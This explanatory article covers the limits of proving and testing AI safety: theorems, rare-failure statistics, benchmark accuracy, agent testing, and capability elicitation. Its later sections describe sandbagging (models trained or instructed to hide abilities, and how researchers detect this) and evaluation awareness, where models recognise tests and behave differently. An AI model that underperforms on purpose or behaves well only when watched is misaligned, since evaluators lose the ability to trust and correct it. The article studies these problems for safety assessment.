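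In October 2026, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time. NP-completeness does not depend on this conjecture. The refutation shows that 3-SAT is easier than researchers had assumed, but it doesn't provide a polynomial-time method, the usual standard for "quick", and whether one exists remains an open question.

NP-completeness also concerns the hardest networks, so a particular network may be easy to verify. The competition's winner settled all 186 collision-avoidance questions, each within about two minutes, because good bounds fix the state of many neurons without splitting into cases. It also settled all 100 questions built from 3-SAT.

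### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. Always coming to a halt is one such property. "Never does anything harmful" is another, given an exact definition of harm, so no algorithm can correctly decide whether every program is safe.

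Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, apply similar reasoning to AI systems that judge programs. They prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning at the same time. A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may reply "don't know". It is trusted if people assume that it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

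In the simplest version of Panigrahy and Sharan's proof, system A checks whether programs halt and always outputs some answer. A program G runs A on G itself. If A outputs "halts", G runs forever, and otherwise G stops at once. An accurate A therefore never outputs "halts" for G, because G would then run forever. So G stops. Anyone who trusts A can conclude that G halts, but A cannot output that answer. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to other properties, including whether a program ever enters a state defined as harmful.

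The proof shows less about AI safety than its conclusion may suggest. People can solve the problem only because they assume that A is accurate, and a second AI system that made the same assumption could solve it too. The case A can't solve is a program built around A's own answer, and Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that A could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Their theorem allows the trust in A to rest on a mathematical proof, so it doesn't rule out proving things about A.

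Rice's theorem also allows proofs about particular programs. For example, one line is enough to prove that a program that answers every call with "we are closed" will never reveal a patient's appointment. Engineers can also design a system to be easier to verify, though this usually reduces its performance. One network in the competition, which its designer trained to be verifiable, sorts small photographs into ten classes. It labelled 83.5% of unaltered images correctly, and for 66.0% of the images a verifier could prove that the label would stay correct if each colour value changed by up to 2/255. A version trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 labelled 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%.

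Rice's theorem does not apply directly to a language model with a fixed limit on its input. Such a model has finitely many possible inputs, so in principle an evaluator with an exact rule for judging the outputs could check them all. In practice there are far too many, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ inputs of just 20 tokens. If the model can also write to and read from an unlimited external memory, the combined system no longer has finitely many cases. Panigrahy and Sharan also have a version of their theorem for finite problems. For any time limit, they construct a question that a person who trusts the system can answer with a short proof, but that the system needs nearly the whole time limit to answer.

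### The dispute over guaranteed-safe AI

Some researchers want to make proof the basis of AI safety. Tegmark and Omohundro call it "the only path to controllable AGI" (AI that matches people across most tasks) in *Provably safe systems* (2023). *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general scheme with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification within that model.

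The effort of writing proofs used to be a strong argument against such plans, but it is now a weaker one. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that the leading models of late 2025 crossed a threshold in formal proof. People have "no need to trust what they propose", because a proof checker rejects any mistake. AI can also help write verifiers. Vibecheck, the tool that came second in the competition, took two months' work with the coding assistant Claude Code and settled 3,108 questions without an incorrect answer.

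Nobody knows how to write a specification for "harmless", and proofs that take less computation do not solve that problem. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) defines a set of harmful responses but describes listing its members as not feasible. An "oracle" decides whether a response is harmful, and it may be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. The method adds up the probabilities of the harmful responses it finds, which proves a lower bound on the risk for one prompt. If the oracle is a classifier, the theorem is about what that classifier labels harmful. Harmful responses that the classifier misses are not counted, and the proof cannot reveal that they were missed.

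The model of the world raises a similar problem. One set of questions in the competition concerns a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. Nobody can specify every image a camera might take, so the designers attached a second network that generates images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The winner settled all 60 questions, 59 of them with proofs. Those proofs cover only the images that the second network can generate, which may not include, for example, a wet taxiway at dusk.

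Supporters of guaranteed safety can reply that a useful proof doesn't need a definition of "harmless". The dental practice could place a short conventional program between its AI assistant and the diary that rejects clashing bookings. Engineers can specify and prove that behaviour, and the guarantee holds whatever the assistant does, even if the supplier replaces the language model, provided that all bookings pass through the program. This approach works for harms that someone can define and the program can block. It doesn't protect a caller whom the assistant wrongly tells to wait a week with a swollen jaw, because no program of that kind can recognise all bad advice.

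## What samples can say about failure rates

No proof covers the dental assistant's advice, so an evaluator who wants to know how often the advice is bad has to test a sample of calls and count the failures. This works well when failures are fairly common. Estimating the rate of rare failures takes much larger samples, and for the rarest it takes more trials than anyone can run and judge.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

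Suppose the assistant fails in a proportion $p$ of calls, and one call has no effect on the next. It gets a single call right with probability $1-p$, and $n$ calls in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. An evaluator who sees $n$ calls without a failure can rule out any failure rate that would have made such a clean run unlikely. By convention, "unlikely" usually means a chance of at most 5%:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05$$

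Taking logarithms gives $n \ge \ln 0.05 / \ln(1-p)$. The top of this fraction is about −3, and for small $p$ the bottom is close to $-p$, so

$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at one trial per second | Failures a day at this rate, with a billion requests a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 minutes | 1 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 35 days | 1,000 |
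| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 95 years | 1 |

The evaluator can then claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$. This means that if the rate were $p$ or higher, a run of this length with no failures would happen at most one time in 20. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below $p$, because that probability also depends on what the evaluator knew about the system beforehand.

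The rule also works in reverse, so $n$ trials without a failure rule out failure rates above $3/n$. If the assistant enters the right date in all 500 recorded calls, its error rate could still be as high as 0.6%. A practice that takes 50 calls a day might then find a wrong date in the diary about twice a week.

Suppose a developer tries a million prompts on a chatbot and finds no harmful answers. This rules out rates above three in a million, which would be 3,000 harmful answers a day if the chatbot handles a billion requests a day. The true number may be zero, but the developer can't tell from this test whether it is zero or, say, 1,000 a day. At 1,000 a day, there would still have been a 37% chance of finding no harmful answers in the test. A single harmful answer among the million prompts would have raised the upper limit from 3 to about 4.7 in a million.

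In a test of three billion prompts, someone would have to judge three billion answers, and the prompts would have to resemble the requests that users will send. This chatbot's developer may have enough computing power for such a test, since the chatbot answers three billion requests every three days.

### Aircraft and cars

Aviation engineers ran into this limit decades ago. A common requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that this still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

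In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would fail about once every ten billion hours on average, so a single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Running 10,000 copies side by side would cut the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

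Fixing bugs during the test helps, but not enough. Butler and Finelli took data on six programs that became more reliable as programmers removed bugs, and extended the trend to the required level. They estimated that finding the last bug that had to be removed would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

With redundant versions of a program, evaluators could test each version to a feasible level and multiply the failure rates, but only if the versions fail independently. Suppose three teams write the same program separately, and the aircraft follows the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than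 they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that causes one version to fail is more likely to cause another to fail. A developer who uses one language model to check another can't simply multiply their failure rates either, since both may fail on the same request.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied similar arithmetic to self-driving cars. In 2013, human drivers in the United States had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a lower rate, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death, which is $3/p$ again. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015. If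 self-driving cars were about as safe as human drivers, estimating their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show a lower injury rate.

Derek Jones (2025) objected in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list about system safety, that the number of years depends on the size of the fleet. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day for 250 days a year, they would take 14 years to cover 8.8 billion miles and less than six months to cover 275 million. Jones is right that a large manufacturer can gather the miles, but it would do so with cars already on public roads, and Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer can show before release. Strigini, who defended their conclusion in the same discussion, noted that the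 calculation also assumes that the car and the way people use it stay the same. A major software update could make the earlier miles much weaker evidence.

### What earlier evidence can add

An evaluator rarely starts from nothing. The developer may have built good systems before, or the new system may differ little from one with a long record. Bayesian statistics combines such prior evidence with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini first worked out the case of an evaluator with almost no prior evidence. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability of at least another $t$ hours without one is

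$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

If an evaluator knows nothing about a system beforehand and it then runs for 1,000 hours without failing, it has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failing, but a 95% chance only for the next 53. A 50% chance of running for a billion hours without failing requires a billion hours of testing without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini concede that such complete ignorance is unrealistic, so they also ask what an evaluator would have to believe beforehand to need less testing.

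In their example, the evaluator wants a 50% chance that the system will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000. Under one set of prior beliefs that leads to this result, the system has a 45.8% chance of lasting a million hours before any testing. A test without failures raises that to 50%. Nearly all the confidence therefore comes from the prior beliefs, which the evaluator has to justify with something other than the test.

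A development method's good track record gives only limited grounds for confidence in the next system. If the method has met a very strict reliability target in all $n$ previous projects, and the evaluator knows nothing else about it, the probability that it will do so again is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes, that leaves about an 8% chance that the next system will miss the target. The formula also assumes that the new project is similar to the old ones, and the evaluator has to know that the earlier systems met the target. Bridge engineers can gain further confidence by designing for a heavier load than the bridge will carry. Software has no general equivalent, because its failures tend to come from particular combinations of inputs rather than too much of one identifiable stress.

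Littlewood and Strigini expect that combining several kinds of prior evidence can support somewhat stronger claims than testing alone, but not the several orders of magnitude stronger that an airliner would require. A proof can also rule out some failures, such as double bookings.

Another option is to design the wider system so that no single program has to be extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry that did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. An evaluator can check that figure with about 30,000 failure-free trials, and separate safety mechanisms have to supply the rest of the protection. Aviation guidance of the same period set no numerical target for software errors because its writers did not trust the available methods of estimating them.

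### Forecasting failures that the test did not contain

Under the $3/p$ rule, each trial counts only as a success or failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from a test by putting the same query to a model many times. A query that produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts will probably look safe to an evaluator who tries it once. The share of answers that show the behaviour is the query's "elicitation probability". This probability is very low for most queries, and much of the risk often comes from the few queries where it is highest.

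To forecast how high it will go in a larger set of queries, Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate, for example, the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds. Their method assumes that, for large $n$,

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants that the evaluator estimates from the ten riskiest queries in the test. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-4}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-3}$. Making the set of queries ten times as large reduced the exponent from 4 to 3, which is a factor of 0.75. The forecast for 10,000 queries is therefore $10^{-2.25}$, and for 100,000 it is about $10^{-1.69}$, or 2%. The evaluator has tested 1,000 queries, none of which produced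 the behaviour more than about once in 1,000 answers, but can expect to find one among 100,000 that does so once in 50.

Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on queries that try to get instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the riskiest ones. The forecasts' average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, but most of the large errors involved probabilities so small that the absolute difference was slight.

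Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, for efficiency. A smaller experiment counted any answer that contained a telltale keyword, such as "bleach" for chlorine gas, and its forecasts were also fairly accurate.

Low probabilities add up over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives a similar formula for the chance that at least one of $n$ future queries will have a risk above a chosen threshold. The formula multiplies the probabilities for the individual queries, so the queries must be independent draws from the same source as the test queries.

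The method of Jones and colleagues also assumes that future queries come from the same source, and that the shape of the extreme end of the distribution can be inferred from the ten riskiest queries. They tested it on sets up to about 1,000 times as large as the original sample. They expect it to work on larger sets, but haven't shown this. They leave the calculation of uncertainty margins to later work, so a forecast of this kind counts as "indicated" on the four-level scale, not yet as "estimated with a stated error".

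### Accuracy on a benchmark and accuracy beyond it

Evaluators also need to decide which questions a score is meant to cover. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the benchmark's fixed set of questions. Generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all questions of the kind the benchmark represents.

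Suppose the dental assistant gets 470 of 500 recorded calls right, and always does the same thing when it hears the same recording. Its benchmark accuracy is 94%, with no margin of error, because repeating the test would give the same score. The margin is about two percentage points when 94% is used as an estimate for the practice's other calls, since another 500 calls might have included more hard ones. Playing each recording ten times would not reduce that margin. An evaluator who treated the 5,000 results as 5,000 separate calls would report a margin of 0.7 points, which is far too small.

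A language model's benchmark score is uncertain because most models vary their answers to the same question and because the benchmark includes only a sample of the possible questions. Repeating the questions reduces the first uncertainty, but only adding more questions reduces the second. NIST's *New Report* notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, which covers the wider set of questions the benchmark represents. A buyer who relies on benchmark accuracy may therefore choose a model that is better only on the benchmark's questions.

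Keller and colleagues recommend generalised linear mixed models for estimating generalised accuracy. In a simple version, the chance $P$ that a model answers a question correctly depends on the model's ability and the question's difficulty:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \text{ability} - \text{difficulty}$$

The statistical model uses many results to estimate the systems' abilities and the questions' difficulties together, and treats the questions as a sample from a larger population. Keller and colleagues applied this approach to 22 language models on three benchmarks. Its accuracy estimates were similar to those of simpler methods, with narrower margins of error. Those narrower margins depend on more assumptions, usually including one about how the difficulties are distributed. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data.

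The approach can also distinguish models or tasks with the same average score. A group of models scored about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments are valid. They tended to get each table question consistently right or consistently wrong, but their answers on the arguments varied more from one attempt to the next. A user could learn to avoid the kinds of table question the models get wrong, but would find it harder to predict which arguments a model will misjudge. On GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. Evaluators therefore can't rely on their own sense of difficulty to pick the cases a model is most likely to get wrong.

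Generalised accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark. A mixed model can reduce the margin around 94% for the practice's usual calls, but it can't extend the result to kinds of calls missing from the sample. The $3/p$ rule also still applies, because a sample without failures provides very little information for estimating a failure rate.

### Where the calculation breaks down

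All of these methods need independent cases, or at least a correct account of how the cases depend on each other, and test prompts often come in families. If a developer fills in 1,000 templates to make a million prompts, and the versions of each template all succeed or fail together, the test contains only 1,000 independent cases. A test with no failures then rules out failure rates above three in 1,000, rather than three in a million. Running the same prompt repeatedly creates the same problem. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) handles this with mixed models that give each prompt its own baseline, so that several answers to one prompt do not count as independent evidence.

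Someone also has to mark the answers, which Butler and Finelli noted can take much longer than running the program. This is one reason developers of language models often use another model as an automated judge. If the judge misses half of the harmful answers, a million answers that it marks as clean rule out only rates above six in a million, instead of three. If it misses every harmful answer of a certain kind, its clean verdicts provide no evidence about that kind, however many there are. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 will also produce about 1,000 false alarms in a million answers, and people will have to look through them to find the few real failures. Evaluators can correct for these errors only if they know the judge's error rates, and measuring how often it misses rare failures requires examples of those failures.

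Random sampling is a poor guide to what an attacker can do. If one prompt in ten billion makes a chatbot reveal dangerous instructions, a test of a million random prompts will almost certainly miss it. An attacker doesn't choose prompts at random, and can reuse and share one that works. The failure rate then depends on how many people use that prompt, which the developer can't predict from a sample. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who do not adapt to the model's answers. Evaluators can search for failures as an attacker would, but they may miss the worst prompt, and they may find failures too rare to matter in ordinary use.

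Ordinary use can also differ from the test, as when the dental practice starts treating children. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists several reasons why testers struggle to generalise from tests of AI, including the systems' sensitivity to small changes in input and how quickly developers change them. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a response to another NIST draft, reports preliminary results from more than 500 benchmark runs on 14 leading models, and cites a growing number of field reports of AI agents doing worse in real use than on benchmarks. Some models may also behave differently in a test because they recognise it as one.

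Repairs can also make the sample out of date. If a developer retrains the chatbot after finding a failure, the earlier failure-free trials were run on the old version. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make the system. Rerunning the old prompts is a useful check, but if the developer used them to guide the repair, they are no longer a fair sample of what users will ask.

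### Agents and the assumptions behind conventional tests

Most of these problems are worse for AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps and use tools such as email or a database. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 testing practices, mainly from American, British and NATO documents, and identifies eight assumptions behind them. It argues that all eight hold less well for agents.

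| What conventional tests assume | How agents weaken the assumption |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort the possible behaviour into classes and try examples of each | An agent can combine its tools into sequences of actions that nobody listed |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | An agent chooses what to look up while it works |
| The connected tools and services stay within a known set | The system may gain new tools or helper agents after the test |
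| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Each step affects the next, so a small early difference can change the whole run |
| Results stay valid until someone declares a change to the system | An agent's stored memories can change its behaviour without a new software version |
| The objective stays fixed | An agent breaks its goal into smaller ones and may drift away from the original |
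| Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | Agents respond to each other's output, which the testers of a single agent did not supply |
| A person can supervise the system and step in | An agent may act too fast, or too obscurely, for a person to intervene in time |

Calculating an agent's success rate on a task from its individual actions is risky because the steps can depend on each other. If an agent gets each of 50 steps right 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes the whole task 61% of the time. But an agent that misreads the first email may get the next 49 steps wrong, or it may notice the mistake and recover. An evaluator therefore has to sample whole tasks, which take longer to run and judge, so the sample will usually be smaller. Differences between runs can also hide the effect the evaluator wants to measure. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis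 in which seven of ten recent methods for coordinating agents had effects smaller than the normal variation between runs.

Memory makes it hard to tell when a test result no longer applies. Suppose the dental assistant keeps notes on callers and, after two months, infers from them that a certain patient usually cancels. It starts offering her appointments to other people. Nobody repeats the test because the supplier hasn't changed anything, but the original 500 calls could not have shown this behavior.

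Richard and colleagues mostly inferred these problems from descriptions of agents and tests, and did not measure how wrong real results are. They also could not see classified or informal practice, which may already address some of the problems. They conclude that evaluators can still support narrower claims, such as how much an agent's results vary between runs on a defined set of missions, and should state when the evidence expires and who is responsible for renewing it. The dental practice could accept its test result for three months, or until the assistant's notes cover a set number of patients, then retest the assistant with its notes on a new sample of calls.

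## What a clean test result leaves open: hidden abilities and systems that notice the test

Every estimate from a sample assumes that the system behaves in the test as it will in use. This assumption can be wrong because the test failed to bring out something the system can do, or because the system recognised the test and behaved differently. Both problems matter most when a good result means that nothing happened, for example that a model couldn't help design a weapon or didn't try to deceive anyone.

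### Why a low score doesn't show that an ability is missing

If a system completes a task, and neither luck nor a leaked answer explains the success, the system can do the task. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the evaluator may not have found the conditions under which it succeeds. Elicitation means trying to bring out an ability, for instance with clearer instructions, more time, better tools or extra training.

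In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup of a reasoning test called ARC-AGI-3. It scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, verified that result. The lower score is still useful for comparing models tested on the same setup, but as an estimate of the most the model could score, it was about 30 percentage points too low.

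The software around a model can make an even bigger difference. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports the company's evaluations of the model at release. On one automated test of research skills, an experimental scaffold (software that gives a model tools and organises its work) more than doubled the model's performance compared with Anthropic's standard scaffold.

Barnett and Thiergart write in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that evaluations "can establish lower bounds on AI capabilities", but not upper bounds (quoted in Mahran, *What Lies Beyond Perception*, 2026). A test can show that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but it cannot rule out that the model is more capable.

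A buyer can often ignore this. If an assistant can't handle cancellations as the supplier delivers it, the dental practice gains little from knowing that other instructions might have helped. But a dangerous ability matters even if the evaluator doesn't find it, because someone with more time may later find a setup that reveals it.

A low score is better evidence that a model lacks an ability if the developer has retrained the model to bring out that ability, rather than only reworded the questions. Mahran cites experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues on models that researchers had deliberately trained to perform like much weaker ones. Further training on a few good examples often recovered the hidden ability. In experiments by Hofstätter and colleagues, better prompts were enough to recover hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions, but one model's programming ability appeared only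 after further training.

### What the evaluator can distinguish

Poor elicitation is a problem with how the evaluator questions the system. Mahran points out that the evaluator is also limited in how much they can distinguish.

Suppose an examiner shows a system worked solutions to mathematics problems. Each solution has a final answer from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either sound or flawed, which makes 20 kinds of solution. The examiner looks only at final answers, so she can distinguish only 10. To pass, the system must return a solution with the same final answer as the one she showed it.

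A system that notices flawed reasoning and one that reads only the final answers can both pass. If both always send back a sound solution with the right final answer, their replies are identical. But a system that misreads every 8 as a 3 can't pass if the examiner tries both numbers, because it gives the same reply to each. A pass therefore shows that the system distinguishes at least as much as the examiner does, but not how much more. Mahran calls this a partition theory, because each agent divides the possible inputs into groups whose members it can't tell apart.

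Mahran proves that no other test this examiner could grade would show more about what the system distinguishes. In principle, a capable model could also behave exactly like a weaker one, and no study of behaviour alone could then tell them apart, however hard the questions. So a developer who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must assume that the model is performing as well as it can.

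Treating every failure as a sign of hidden ability would make matters worse. In Mahran's example, that rule would wrongly flag the system that misreads 8 as 3, whose weakness is real, and miss the one that detects flawed reasoning but never reveals that it does.

The theorem shows that such imitation is possible, not that any model does it or could work out how. It also assumes that a system either distinguishes two inputs or doesn't, whereas real systems do so with varying reliability. And it bounds only what a system can distinguish, which is just part of being able to do a task. Any system that can copy its prompt word for word counts as distinguishing every prompt, even if it understands none of them. Language models can do this, so the lower bound that the theory guarantees is little evidence of their competence.

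The theory is more useful for choosing additional evidence. A second evaluator helps only if it detects something that the first one misses, so five automated judges with the same blind spot are no better than one. A model's explanation of its answer adds little if the model controls both, but a log that the model can't write to is independent evidence.

Evaluators can also change the model itself. Mahran reports that Tice and colleagues added random noise to models' internal numbers. In all 17 combinations of model and benchmark, some amount of noise raised the scores of models instructed to underperform, while models already performing as well as they could got worse. Tice and colleagues warn that the effect may be weaker on harder benchmarks, where noise may destroy the ability before revealing it.

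### How developers argue that a dangerous ability is absent

Developers start with tasks that are easier than the dangerous one. If a model fails those even when testers try hard to draw out its abilities, it probably can't do the dangerous task either. Anthropic tested several versions of Opus 4.6, including some without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and counted the best score any version achieved.

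This argument no longer applies once models pass the easier tasks. Opus 4.6 solved nearly 100% of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, when it had 30 attempts at each. It also roughly reached the thresholds Anthropic had set for ruling out that a model could do the whole job of one of its junior remote researchers. Anthropic then needed another reason to think the model lacked this ability, although passing the easier tests did not show that the model had it.

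That reason was mainly the judgement of its own staff. None of 16 employees in a survey believed that Opus 4.6 could replace such a researcher, even with better tools in the near future. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that three of the 16 had at first thought this likely and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after a follow-up, and METR suspects that being asked again may have put pressure on them. Following up only with people who gave the worrying answer could also reduce the number of such answers but not increase it.

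METR did not think such a survey would reliably catch an emerging dangerous ability, and recommended more rigorous tests. It believed evaluators could still build tests that put an upper bound on what current models can do. This need not contradict Mahran, if the evaluators state that the bound depends on good elicitation and a cooperative model. The survey counts as "indicated" on the four-level scale because it measures what 16 people believe about the ability.

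To assess the risk from biological weapons, Anthropic ran a trial in which people used the model to help write a laboratory protocol. The protocols still contained critical errors that made them unworkable, so Anthropic concluded that the model was below its next danger threshold. But the company said substantial uncertainty remained, partly because it knew little about who might attempt an attack and which abilities they would need.

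Anthropic also looked for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Another Claude model read 1,000 randomly chosen records from the tests of dangerous abilities, and a researcher checked those it flagged. They found no explicit case. Anthropic then compared versions from different stages of training on about 200 tasks, since a model that starts to hide an ability partway through training might suddenly do worse. Eight tasks showed a marked drop. Anthropic attributed six of the drops to refusals, a quirk in how the model handled short contexts, and tests that were already nearly saturated. It had no clear explanation for the other two, both in the group covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but thought harmless variation was likely. It acknowledged that these checks could easily miss subtle sandbagging that the model never mentions in its reasoning.

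Assessments of later releases rely even more on judgement. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model from later in 2026, had saturated many of the formal tests. Based on expert attacks, trials with users, tabletop exercises and surveys, Anthropic decided that the model fell short of the highest thresholds for biology and research.

The evidence on influence campaigns was more limited. A version of the model without refusal training scored at or near the maximum on the test. But nobody had measured how well it could manipulate real people, so its effect on them was rated "not assessed" on the four-level scale, and Anthropic said the model had not conclusively passed the threshold.

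A developer can avoid relying on such a judgement by preparing as if the model had the ability. Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be slightly below its top level for hacking but applied the safeguards meant for that level. For Opus 4.6, it wrote a separate report arguing that the risk of sabotage was low, so it did not have to rely on the disputed claim about automating research. Evaluators can then test the safeguards, but the same difficulty arises if the model recognises those tests.

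### Two models that pass the same test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model can have this ability without planning to deceive anyone. Suppose a supplier records all its test calls in a quiet room, while the dental practice's patients ring from the street. The assistant may do better in the test simply because there is no traffic noise. A model could also infer from a contrived story that it is being tested and choose its answer accordingly. In both cases, the evaluator sees better results than the practice does.

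Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, presents this as a problem of identification, meaning whether the evidence can single out one explanation. Two models could give the same responses, with the same probabilities, to everything in a test, even though only one of them behaves well outside it. Because the test produces the same data for both, no analysis of the data can reveal which model the evaluator has. Santos-Grueiro calls this "normative indistinguishability".

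The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The test covers a finite set of interactions and leaves others out.
- Models can respond to cues that distinguish a test from real use.
- Two models exist that behave alike within the test and differently outside it.

The theorem assumes that such a pair exists, and its conclusion follows almost at once from that assumption. The assumption is reasonable for large language models, which can behave in many ways that fit any limited set of observations. To show that such behaviour can occur, Santos-Grueiro also trained a small model that behaved differently when the signs of a test were explicit. But the theorem doesn't establish how likely ordinary training is to produce the badly behaved model, and Santos-Grueiro presents it as a conditional result, not a universal impossibility.

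The proof would work without the assumption about cues, but cues make the problem much harder to avoid. If a model had no cues to distinguish a test from real use, an evaluator could draw test cases at random from real use. The two models might still differ on untested requests, but a large enough sample would let the evaluator put a limit on how often they did. If the model can distinguish a test from real use, it may answer the same request differently in each, and collecting more test answers doesn't help.

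Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far behaviour can differ, assuming that test and use are equally likely beforehand:

$$V \le \sqrt{2I}$$

Here $V$ is the largest possible difference between how often any kind of response occurs in the test and in use. $I$ is the amount of information the model's input carries about whether the model is being tested or used. If $I$ is zero, the model can't behave differently in the two settings. If $I$ is 0.005, in units where a fair coin toss carries 0.69, then $V$ is at most 0.1. In that case, a model that never gave a harmful answer in the test could still give one to up to 10% of real requests.

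More realistic tests lower $I$, so they reduce how much a system's behaviour can differ. But keeping the difference below one in a million would require an $I$ of no more than about $5 \times 10^{-13}$, which no evaluator could plausibly show. Realistic tests can therefore help to rule out large differences, but not the rare failures that matter most for catastrophic risks.

### How well models recognise tests

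In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from evaluations and 333 from ordinary use. Each model read a record and answered up to five questions about it, such as whether its main purpose was to get something done or to assess a model. The record's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation.

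Li and colleagues report the results as AUROC, which is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen test record higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest model in each of the three commercial families did best within its family. Most of these models date from early 2026 or before, so the strongest models at the end of 2026 may well do better.

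The method affects such figures. Questions that worked well for one model worked poorly for others, so Li and colleagues chose a separate set for each. They also found that the AI model in the conversation accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores for records of real use. Every judge rated conversations with Claude models as more like real use. A study that took all its real conversations from Claude users could therefore make models appear better at spotting tests than they are.

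Li and colleagues asked models directly, which could make them more suspicious. AUROC partly corrects for this, since it doesn't change if suspicion rises equally for all records. The method also assumes that models answer honestly, which nobody has been able to check. A model that hides its awareness would get a low score, so this measurement too gives a lower bound on awareness.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied 37 smaller models that anyone can download. On 500 conversations, 24 of the models did better than chance at recognizing tests. The best reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Training a model to follow instructions raised its score by 0.05 to 0.17, while models ten times as large scored about 0.07 higher on average.

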